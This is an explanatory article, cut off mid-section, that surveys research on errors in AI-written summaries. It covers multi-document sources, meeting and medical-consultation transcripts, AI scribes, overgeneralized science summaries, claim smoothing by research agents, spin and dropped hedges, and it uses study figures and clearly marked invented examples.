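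The order of the documents can affect how much space a summary gives each side. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites research in which summaries of tweets favoured whichever dialect group came first. Such a summary might misrepresent the balance of opinion even if each sentence in it is faithful.

Reconciling the sources before writing seems to help. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) proposes explicitly merging the sources' claims in a separate step before the model puts the result into words. For the factory fire, the merged claims could list two death tolls, 12 from the fire service and 17 from the doctor. The researchers found that this step preserved disagreement more reliably across model families and sizes. When the model reconciled the sources while writing, the results depended heavily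 on the model and the prompt. The separate step can still introduce errors, as summarizing a chunk can. If it records claims about the 2019 fire as claims about Tuesday's, the final text will probably repeat the mistake.

### When no document covers the subject

People who ask for a summary of a subject across several documents usually assume that the documents mention it. Belem and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They paired each of 250 groups of documents with a subtopic that fitted the general theme but didn't appear in any of the documents, and told the models to answer "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B declined most often, including in 71% of the news cases. The models were generally less likely to decline when they were given more documents.

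Newer models still have this problem, at least when they answer questions. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports how often models made up answers about people or things that the documents never mention. With 32,000 tokens of text, 7 of 35 models did this less than 10% of the time, and the best, GLM 4.5, about 1% of the time. With 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%. These are each model's best results across several settings, so the rates in ordinary use could be higher.

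*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes a similar test, in which GLM-4.6's rate of invented answers rose from 10% to 79% as the input grew. Qwen3-Next-80B's rate fell from 41% at 32,000 tokens to 15% at 200,000. In the first study, the same model's best rates were 7% and 10%. Invented answers usually become more common with longer inputs, but a single model's rate can vary widely with the test and its settings.

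## What goes wrong when the source is a conversation?

People in a conversation leave out what everyone present already knows, while journalists write for strangers, so they name people and explain the background. A transcript also includes the speakers' questions, interruptions and changes of mind.

Here is an invented transcript in which three people plan a charity dinner:

| Line | Speaker | Words |
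|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | The hall costs £400 for the evening. |
| 2 | Ben | I rang the caterer yesterday. He can't do the 14th. |
| 3 | Ana | Let's move the dinner to the 21st, then. |
| 4 | Carla | Have the speakers confirmed? |
| 5 | Ben | I'll ask them today. |
| 6 | Ana | Actually, let's keep the 14th and find another caterer. |
| 7 | Ben | Carla, could you do the posters? |
| 8 | Carla | I'm away until Thursday. |
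| 9 | Ben | Thursday's fine. |
| 10 | Carla | The hall gives charities a quarter off, by the way, and we qualify. |

Each of these summary sentences gets it wrong:

| Difficulty | Lines | Wrong summary | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and speaker turns | 2 | Ben can't do the 14th. | "He" is the caterer. |
| Withdrawn proposal | 3, 6 | The dinner will be on the 21st. | Ana went back to the 14th. |
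| Question taken for a statement | 4, 5 | The speakers have confirmed. | Nobody knows yet. |
| Implicit agreement | 7–9 | Carla can't do the posters because she is away. | She will do them from Thursday. |
| Fact spread over several turns | 1, 10 | The hall will cost £400. | It will cost £300. |

The wrong price matches line 1 exactly, so a check that compares each claim only with its best-matching line would pass it. Even a careful writer would find the exchange about the posters hard to summarize, because Carla never says yes. "Carla will do the posters" is an inference, although most people at the meeting would probably accept it.

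### Interviews and council meetings

*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council meetings, each 800 to 1,200 words long. For each conversation, five models each wrote three short summaries, one per topic. About three quarters of the topics were central to the conversation, and the rest were marginal. Professional linguistic annotators judged all 3,966 summary sentences and explained every error they found.

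| Model | Interviews, main topics | Interviews, marginal topics | Meetings, main topics | Meetings, marginal topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.8% | 13.6% | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| WizardLM-30B | 14.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 26.2% |
| WizardLM-13B | 17.4% | 27.2% | 15.8% | 25.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 17.6% | 36.8% |
| WizardLM-7B | 29.1% | 36.4% | 21.3% | 42.4% |

*Share of sentences that the conversation does not support. A number followed by "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.*

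The summaries averaged fewer than three sentences, but many still contained an error. For main topics, GPT-3.5 Turbo made at least one error in 22% of its interview summaries and 11% of its meeting summaries. The models tested date from 2023, so these rates don't describe current models.

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models were not necessarily more faithful, though their own figures are more mixed. Within the WizardLM family, the larger models made fewer errors per sentence on main topics, but going from 13 to 30 billion parameters brought almost no improvement on marginal topics.

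When the speakers had barely mentioned a topic, most of the models added outside information about it. GPT-3.5 Turbo did this much less. It often wrote about something else from the conversation instead, and occasionally stated that the speakers had not discussed the topic.

Many of the other errors came from material that was in the transcript:

| Error | Summary | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | The current fleet is over budget and overdue. | The fleet that will replace it is. |
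| Opinion stated as fact | Airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves. | One person holds this opinion. |
| Wrong tense or modality | A judge has allowed students who did not pass to potentially graduate. | The ruling *could* allow it. |
| Wrong inference | Three carmakers plan to cut 300,000 jobs. | Their figures add up to 100,000. |
| Small shift in meaning | A trial will begin on Monday. | It will resume on Monday. |

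Tang and colleagues had to add two categories, "opinion stated as fact" and "wrong inference", to an error scheme based on short chats. Opinions are a particular problem in interviews and meetings, where a summary that omits the speaker's name can present one side of an argument as a finding.

Errors of this kind are also harder to detect than outside information. When GPT-4 judged single sentences, its balanced accuracy was 80% to 90% on marginal topics but only 65% to 68% on main ones (guessing gives 50% on either). Tang and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because summaries of main topics contain less outside information, which judges catch fairly easily.

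The true error rates may be somewhat higher than those in the table. The annotators did not look for errors that arise only between sentences, such as events in the wrong order. *TofuEval* was also one of the two datasets in which *Averaging Bias* found unsupported claims in sentences that people had labelled faithful.

### What the speakers leave unsaid

In one short dialogue, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late and asks her to pick up Johnny. She can't, and reminds him that Tuesdays are his days for the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son", which is probably right, though neither Greg nor Betsy says so.

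In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) use the term "circumstantial inference" for a claim in a summary that the conversation suggests but contains no direct evidence for. They explain such claims with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. For example, two parents talking about their son Johnny have no reason to tell each other whose son he is, so a summary that calls him their son has to infer it.

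Some of these inferences are much weaker. In another dialogue, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey", and the summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. The word doesn't establish that relationship, since Greg also calls Betsy "honey".

Ferracane and colleagues had two linguists mark the unsupported parts of summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model. One of the researchers then sorted these errors by type, along with errors by BART, an older summarization model.

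| | GPT-4 and Alpaca | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstantial inferences, as a share of all errors | 38% | 1% |
| Logical errors, as a share of all errors | 17% | Over 50% |
| Information attributed to the wrong source, as a share of reference errors | 58% | 5% |

About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error, a smaller share than for the older systems. Nearly all of BART's reference errors were failures to identify whom a pronoun or noun referred to. The newer models more often attributed a statement to the wrong person, and the resulting sentence can still read well.

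Older error schemes had no suitable category for circumstantial inferences. They mostly sorted errors by the part of the sentence that was wrong, such as the subject, a pronoun or a negation. In the "their son" example, the model didn't replace a correct word from the dialogue with a wrong one. Pagnoni and colleagues' scheme for news would put this error under "not in the article", together with inventions that have no basis in the source. BART made so few circumstantial inferences that researchers studying its errors had little reason to give them their own category.

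Whether such an inference matters depends on the conversation. Bao and colleagues' annotators might well have called "their son" benign. Ferracane and colleagues contrast that inference with a summary of a doctor's appointment that infers diabetes from talk about blood sugar.

### Notes from medical consultations

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to check before it enters the patient's record. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied this task with GPT-4. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 transcripts from PriMock, a collection of mock primary-care consultations between real clinicians and actors.

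For each of the 450 resulting notes, two doctors from a group of 50 checked every sentence against the transcript and looked for relevant parts that the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
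| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

The notes averaged 29 sentences, so a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence meant about two hallucinations for every five notes. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, in which the note contradicted what someone had said. The rest got the context wrong (17%) or claimed a false cause (10%).

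Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note with instructions for colleagues and patients on what to do next. Asgari and colleagues report 21% for the plan, 10.5% for the assessment and 5.2% for the symptoms. These appear to be percentages of all 191 hallucinations, which would put about 40 of the 84 major ones in the plan.

The prompt made a large difference, mainly to omissions:

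| Procedure, 25 notes each | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt with a revised template and style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Extract a list of facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |

The revised prompt included instructions to record all important negative findings, keep quantities, and mark a problem's status as "unknown" if the transcript did not give it. The drop from 4 major hallucinations to 1 could easily be chance, but the drop in omissions is more convincing. In a separate series of prompts for notes with a fixed data format, major omissions fell from 61 to 0 and minor ones from 130 to 54, while hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3.

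The experiment that extracted the facts first did much worse. It produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total, so the overall rate of 1.47% partly reflects a design that the researchers rejected.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best prompts led to fewer errors than human note-takers make. The human figures, one error and four omissions per note, come from an earlier study with other reviewers, so the comparison is weak. They also compared prompts on the same consultations they had used to improve them, and results on new consultations might have been worse. They have a commercial interest as well, since Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2024) all list Tortus AI, a London company, as an affiliation in the preprint, and their starting prompts came from their own product.

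### Medical scribes in use

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report a trial with real patients at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them:

- 18% left out something that the physician would have included.
- 11.5% contained invented information.
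- 9.3% contained something from the visit that did not belong in the note or that the scribe had attributed to the wrong person.

About 5% of the notes had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One note recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Another attributed a comment about a side effect to the patient when the clinician had made it. A third listed a blood test as due in one week instead of one week before the next appointment.

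The physicians judged notes on their own visits, typically about four hours later, and did not systematically compare them with a transcript. They would probably have noticed a wrong drug more easily than a small change in what the patient had said.

Fox, Markham and colleagues checked three commercial scribes more strictly in *One note in three* (August 2026), the companion to their study of judges and omissions. They ran 142 consultations through the products and used a language model to list possible errors in the 565 notes. Two models then tried to refute each important error, and a third broke ties. At least one of these errors survived in 31% of the notes. Two clinicians reviewed 33 of the surviving errors and upheld 32.

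This 31% includes omissions, so it is not a hallucination rate. It also includes patient identities and dates that the products invented when they had no patient record to draw on. Without those inventions, the rate was 25%.

Several of the errors are typical of notes written from conversations. Two products wrote up telephone consultations as if the clinician had examined the patient. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note described the rash under "physical examination". A later reader would think the clinician had seen the rash, when the patient had only described it.

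Fox and colleagues also found that two products recorded a treatment as given when the clinician had proposed it and then withdrawn it. According to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), the clinician suggested a thumb splint and then decided on a wrist brace, but the note listed the splint as given to the patient. This is the same mistake as moving the charity dinner to the 21st.

The error count depended heavily on how strict the reviewer was. One of the models confirmed 9% of a sample of possible errors when told to refute an error whenever it defensibly could, and 79% when given a lenient instruction. The share of sampled notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. This may help explain the wide range of published hallucination rates for medical summaries, which *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) puts at 1.47% to 61.6%.

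The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that evaluators found inaccuracies in notes from most of the 20 AI scribe vendors that the province approved. TVN24's *Miało pomagać, jest zagrożeniem. AI wprowadza w błąd lekarzy* reports that 45% of the systems added false information, 12 of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed important facts about the patient's mental health. The test used only two simulated conversations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), so it shows that many products can make such errors but not how often they do.

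Clinicians make errors in their notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's own comparison, in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes for the same visits. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a small outpatient trial in which 18 AI notes scored slightly lower than the clinicians' notes for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5) but higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94).

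### From short dialogues to real meetings

Most research on dialogue summaries used very short conversations. One of the two collections behind Ferracane and colleagues' results is SAMSum, a set of chats that linguists made up. According to Tang and colleagues, the conversations in an earlier benchmark based on SAMSum average 130 words, which is less than a minute of talk at a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute. At that rate, the conversations in *TofuEval* would last about six minutes, and an hour-long meeting would run to about 9,000 words.

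In a longer meeting, people have more time to withdraw a proposal or correct a figure, and they may do so long after the original statement. The same model therefore probably makes errors more often on long meetings than on short chats. Even results from one set of short dialogues don't reliably hold for another. Alpaca was more faithful than BART on DialogSum, which consists of spoken conversations, but less faithful on SAMSum.

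Fox and colleagues' results also suggest that scripted conversations are easier to summarize accurately. Errors remained in 43% of the notes from recorded UK consultations and 28% of those from US ones, but in only 18% and 14% of the notes from two sets of scenarios the researchers wrote, although one of those sets contained deliberate traps. The sets may also differ in length and medical content, so scripting may not be the only reason for the difference.

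A product that works from audio can transcribe a word incorrectly or assign it to the wrong speaker before it starts to write, and tests on clean transcripts miss these errors. One of the Davis notes reported an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram, which could have been either a transcription error or a summarizing error. If the transcript was wrong, the note was faithful to its source but still wrong about the visit. To tell which step failed, someone has to compare the note with both the transcript and the recording.

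## Do summaries of research claim more than the studies found, or the opposite?

A study tests particular people under particular conditions, and a careful report limits its conclusions to those people and conditions. A summary can easily omit these limits because a sentence reads just as well without them, as when "older women" became "people" in the sleeping-pill example.

### Three ways to widen a finding

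Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for three shifts in wording. The examples here come from the sleeping-pill report.

| Shift | Report | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a quantified claim to a generic one | Six of the 24 women on the pill reported dizziness in the morning. | Women who take the pill feel dizzy in the morning. |
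| From past to present tense | Women on the pill slept an average of 32 minutes longer. | Women on the pill sleep an average of 32 minutes longer. |
| From description to recommendation | The pill may help older women with insomnia. | Doctors should consider the pill for older women with insomnia. |

A generic claim, or generic, is a present-tense statement about a whole category, without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%". Generics are vague about how many members of the category they cover, so "Children like sweets" could refer to some children, most or all.

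Peters and Chin-Yee classed a text's conclusions as "generalized" if they contained a generic statement, a result in the present tense or a recommendation, and as "restricted" otherwise. They counted a summary as overgeneralizing if its conclusions were generalized and its source's were restricted. They were measuring faithfulness to the text, so they deliberately didn't assess whether the broader claim was justified.

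None of the three summary sentences in the table follows from the report, so all three are unfaithful under the strict definition. But such shifts vary a great deal in how much they matter, as two examples that the study counts alike show. In one, an abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. That would mislead few readers. In the other, the researchers had concluded that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, which drops the doses, the duration and the comparison, and adds a claim about safety.

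### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts and 600 summaries of full articles. Half of the abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Two experts classified every text, and a third classified 100 texts without knowing which came from models. Agreement was high (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95).

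Overall, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high for the summaries as for the abstracts. The differences between models were much larger, and they are easiest to compare on the 100 medical abstracts:

| Text | Plain request | "Step by step" | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
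| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | | |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

*Share of texts with a generalized conclusion. The first four models are the older group; empty cells were not part of the test.*

In the study's best-known result, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. Those figures are the shares in the table minus the 20% of abstracts that already contained a generalized conclusion.

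Including medical abstracts affected the results. Of the 100 abstracts from the general science journals, 88 already contained a generalized conclusion, so models had few chances to introduce one. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of all 200 abstracts contained 33 more generalized conclusions than the abstracts did, and its medical figures imply that 30 of the 33 came from the medical half. So the models mostly overgeneralized where the researchers had been careful. The study can't detect when a model makes an already broad claim broader.

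Most models rarely made the opposite error of narrowing a claim. With a plain request, ChatGPT-4o widened the conclusions of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of three. Claude 2 was the exception, widening 10 conclusions and narrowing 13 among all 200 abstracts.

The data don't support Peters and Chin-Yee's conclusion that ChatGPT-4.5 differed significantly from the abstracts while Claude models did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 differ by a single summary in the table, and neither result passes the corrected significance threshold that the paper sets for this comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than most of the newer models, but its summaries still had generalized conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did.

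### The comparison with human summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles, all reports of clinical studies, with summaries that medical experts wrote for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries contained generalized conclusions about as often as the articles did. The models' summaries contained them far more often than the experts' did (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

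The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but 4.85 is an odds ratio, which usually exaggerates the difference between two shares. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a generalized conclusion, the models' share would be about 55%. If 50% did, the models' share would be about 83%, so the gap would be large in either case but much less than fivefold.

The ratio also depends on the choice of models. Half of the 600 summaries came from three runs of ChatGPT-4, and the rest from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The odds ratios for individual models ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison leaves out the Claude models, which stayed closest to their sources. The experts may also be unusually careful. A university press office would probably be a less demanding standard, because it has reasons to make a result sound important.

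### Prompts, temperature and newer models

Most models generalized more when asked to be accurate. Instructing them not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by 90% compared with a plain request. The share of DeepSeek's summaries with such a conclusion rose from 46% to 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose share fell.

Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies in the prompt may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it. A simpler possibility is that the prompt didn't indicate that tense and scope mattered for accuracy. The researchers tried only one wording. An outside commentator quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* thought that more work on the prompts might have improved or clarified the results.

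Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0, the most predictable setting, reduced the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. Most people can't do this, because chat products usually don't let them change the temperature.

Most of the newer models in the study overgeneralized more than the older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 did much better than the older ChatGPT-4o. The fairest comparison is between the two LLaMA models, which are the same size and ran with the same prompt and temperature. The share rose from 51% for LLaMA 2 to 89% for LLaMA 3.3. Comparisons with ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek are less controlled because Peters and Chin-Yee used those models through their chat websites, where hidden settings may have affected the results.

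All of these models are now old, and no full replication with models from 2026 seems to have appeared. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the shifts did not reliably occur. He used only one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, and calls the test anecdotal.

### How do people read a generic claim?

Changing "statins reduced the risk of heart attacks in this trial" to the generic "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" would be harmless if readers took both to mean the same thing. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested this with 192 laypeople and 240 experts, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. Each person rated 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent papers: six generics, six in the past tense, and six with a hedge such as "might" or "the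 study suggests". For one question, they rated how widely the conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The researchers also put the questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

People do take generics more broadly. Past-tense versions of the same conclusions scored 0.36 points lower for breadth, and hedged versions 0.30 points lower. The answer also depended on who was reading:

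| Group | Breadth of generics, compared with laypeople |
|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | 0.48 points lower |
| Psychologists | 0.32 points lower |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.25 points higher |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.53 points higher |

A researcher who writes a generic claim and expects colleagues to infer its limits can therefore mislead a lay reader who doesn't infer them. Experts from other fields rated the generic claims much as laypeople did, so knowledge of the field seems to matter more than a postgraduate degree.

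By these results, shifting to a generic is a real error but usually a small one, since a third of a point on a five-point scale is not much. The results also weaken the case for one remedy in the 2025 paper, that developers make models summarize results in the past tense. Laypeople read past-tense conclusions as only somewhat narrower than generics, and much more broadly than the psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Describing the sample, as in "In a trial of 48 women aged 60 to 75", would probably limit the claim more than changing "sleep" to "slept", although the experiment didn't test that.

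The participants saw isolated sentences, without the context that an article or a good summary would have given them. The models' ratings are also weaker evidence than the people's, because fifty answers from one model are not independent opinions and a questionnaire rating doesn't show what the model will write. Still, ChatGPT-5 made a similar choice when asked how best to report a significant finding, picking the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", in 26 of 50 runs. Only 6% of the people who made a choice picked it, while 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment".

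### Scientists overgeneralize too

Peters and colleagues cite several analyses showing that scientists used generics in published papers to describe results from small, unrepresentative samples. The 88 science abstracts with generalized conclusions fit this pattern, though some of those conclusions may have been justified.

An abstract can also claim more than the rest of its paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate how strongly different sections of papers stated the main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. This suggests that even a faithful summary of an abstract could overstate the study, though people need to check the model's ratings.

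Publicity for the 2025 paper also claimed more than the study found. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* states that the models produced "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether conclusions were broader than the source, and said explicitly that they did not assess whether the conclusions were justified.

### Does a summary have to generalize?

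Grawitch objects that the 2025 study treats normal summarizing as an error. He argues that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper and that the discussion section routinely goes further. People read summaries to find out what a result means, which requires some interpretation. In his view, the study shows that models depart from the wording of abstracts, but it can't show whether those departures are exaggerations or reasonable inferences.

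He is right that the method can't separate them, as the coffee and dulaglutide examples show. His point about abstracts is less convincing. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries with full articles, including their discussion sections, and found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 6.72 times as high in the summaries. Thelwall's results also suggest that, in medicine at least, the discussion is often the more cautious part.

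The 2025 paper partly anticipates the objection. It grants that generics can make science more accessible and that the public wants to know what results mean for them now. But it argues that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get the claims in that text, so a summary that broadens those claims is faulty.

This seems right for a doctor who will act on the summary, but less clearly so for lay readers, who may want an explanation as much as a summary. The stronger reply is that simple language doesn't require a wider claim. "In a small trial, older women who took the pill slept about half an hour longer" is easy to understand and keeps the main limits. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, propose a related test of whether the reader can still recover the context that a summary removed. Readers can tell from "in a small trial" that there are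 details to look up, which they can't tell from "The pill improves sleep."

### Overclaiming in research reports by current models

The best evidence on models from 2026 concerns a harder task, in which a model searches for sources and writes a long report with citations. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. They measured this in five steps:

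1. A model extracts the main conclusions from a report.
2. For each conclusion, one model searches the cited documents for support, and another searches them for limits and counterevidence.
3. A model lists the aspects of the conclusion that the documents address, such as cost or performance.
4. It sorts the evidence by aspect, so that findings on the same point stand side by side.
5. A judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means that the overstatement is material.

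Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of the conclusions by GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude models were among the most careful in the 2025 study but not here, which suggests that staying close to one abstract and weighing many papers are different skills.

Some of the overstatements applied a result from one setting to all settings. Others combined separate findings into a claim that nobody had tested. One report concluded that three techniques for running models more efficiently would together keep a very large model fast, although the cited papers had only tested each technique separately. The most extreme overstatements used conclusive language, such as saying that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem in training on data from several hospitals or companies when the method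 only reduces it.

The rates are probably too high. A person who scored a sample of the same conclusions agreed that the overstatement was material in only 62% of the cases the judge had flagged. If that share held for all flagged cases, and the judge missed no material overstatements, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate on the largest set of questions would fall from 29% to about 18%.

Much of the overstatement may also come from the models not reading the documents they cite. On that set, Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on snippets from the search results, which seldom contain a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited, and separately instructed them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence.

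| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

*Share of conclusions with a material overstatement, on 61 questions.*

The last two rows are closest to ordinary summarizing, because the model has the whole source. About half of Sonnet 5's conclusions still claimed too much when it wasn't told to be careful, and a quarter did when it was. The instruction to be careful therefore helped, whereas the 2025 accuracy prompt made the problem worse. The models and the task were different, but so was the request, which was now about the strength of the claims rather than inaccuracies in general.

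### Reversed results

A summary can also get the direction of a finding wrong, for example by reporting that a treatment worked when the trial found no difference. Direction is hard to check automatically because a correct summary may state the comparison the other way round. In one abstract from the 2025 study, patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee operation had more blood clots than those who took enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 turned this into a generic, writing that enoxaparin was more effective than aspirin at preventing clots, but it got the direction right.

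Outright contradictions seem to be rare. *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of scientific papers at several lengths, reports a contradiction rate of at most 0.4% for every model tested, including DeepSeek-R1. The check appears to compare versions of different lengths, so it could miss a result that a model reversed in all of them. Asgari and colleagues found a similar rate in clinical notes, where about 0.4% of sentences contradicted what someone had said. Even a rate this low matters in medicine, because a reader who trusts a reversed result may choose the worse treatment.

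Errors in summaries that combine several trials have been documented for longer. Singha Roy and colleagues cite 2021 work in which neural summaries of clinical trials were fluent but often factually wrong. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), Tang and others found in 2023 that language models sometimes overstated medical evidence and sometimes misrepresented it by being too vague. Singha Roy and colleagues, describing the same work, report that some summaries overstated the evidence by leaving out the subtype of a disease. If a drug has worked only in severe asthma, a summary that omits "severe" could lead readers to recommend it to patients it may not help. These findings predate current models.

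### Spin in the source

Researchers often mistakenly turn "no difference" into "it works" before a model ever summarizes their study. "Spin" is reporting that overstates a treatment's benefit, for example by playing down a result that was not statistically significant. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding of spin in about 60% of abstracts for trials whose main result was not significant.

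One study tested 22 models on 30 abstracts of cancer trials with spin and on versions that researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. In one trial, the estimated effect on time until the cancer progressed was compatible with either treatment being better. The original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the alternative, with results "slightly favoring" it. The rewritten abstract concluded that treatment A was not more effective.

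The models rated the treatment's likely benefit from 0 to 10. On average, they rated it 3.38 points higher after reading the version with spin. Cancer specialists in an earlier experiment had rated it only 0.71 points higher. The models could often recognize spin when asked, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified it correctly in 97% of cases. But even the models that were good at recognizing spin gave inflated ratings.

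Part of that gap is reasonable, because the two versions sometimes contain different facts. One abstract with spin reported a significant benefit in some of the patients, while its rewritten version gave the overall result, which showed none. A model given only the first version has no access to the overall result. But these differences in content don't explain why the specialists, who had the same abstracts, were affected so much less.

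Spin also carried over into summaries. All 22 models rewrote the abstracts in plain language, and three of them then rated the treatments from the rewritten texts alone. Their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had spin, close to the difference spin made in ratings of the abstracts themselves. The experiment doesn't show whether the models also added spin of their own. No people rated the summaries, and ratings from models that are easily swayed by spin are a poor measure of how much of it remains.

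A model that repeats spin may be faithful to the abstract's conclusion but not to the abstract as a whole, since the abstract's earlier figures often don't support that conclusion. When Yun and colleagues told the models to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the average gap fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. The reduction was smaller on a second set of 150 abstracts from other areas of medicine, for which GPT-4o had written the versions without spin. Yun and colleagues tried the two-step prompt only on ratings, so it isn't known whether it would also make summaries more faithful.

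## What happens to hedges and other marks of uncertainty?

A summary can keep the content of a claim and still change how sure of it the reader should be, as when one summary of the sleeping-pill trial dropped the word "may". Several kinds of wording show how certain a claim is:

| Kind of wording | Examples | In a summary of the sleeping-pill trial |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | may, could, possibly | The pill may help older women sleep. |
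| Verbs that don't commit the writer | suggest, appear | The results suggest that the pill helps older women sleep. |
| Attribution | according to | According to the researchers, the pill helps older women sleep. |
| Phrases that leave other explanations open | compatible with, cannot exclude | The dizziness is compatible with a side effect of the pill. |

An entailment test detects a dropped hedge but misses one added to a firm finding, because under strict logic "the pill helps" entails "the pill may help". The added hedge would still leave readers less confident than the source justifies, so researchers who study certainty count changes in both directions.

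### How to measure a change in certainty

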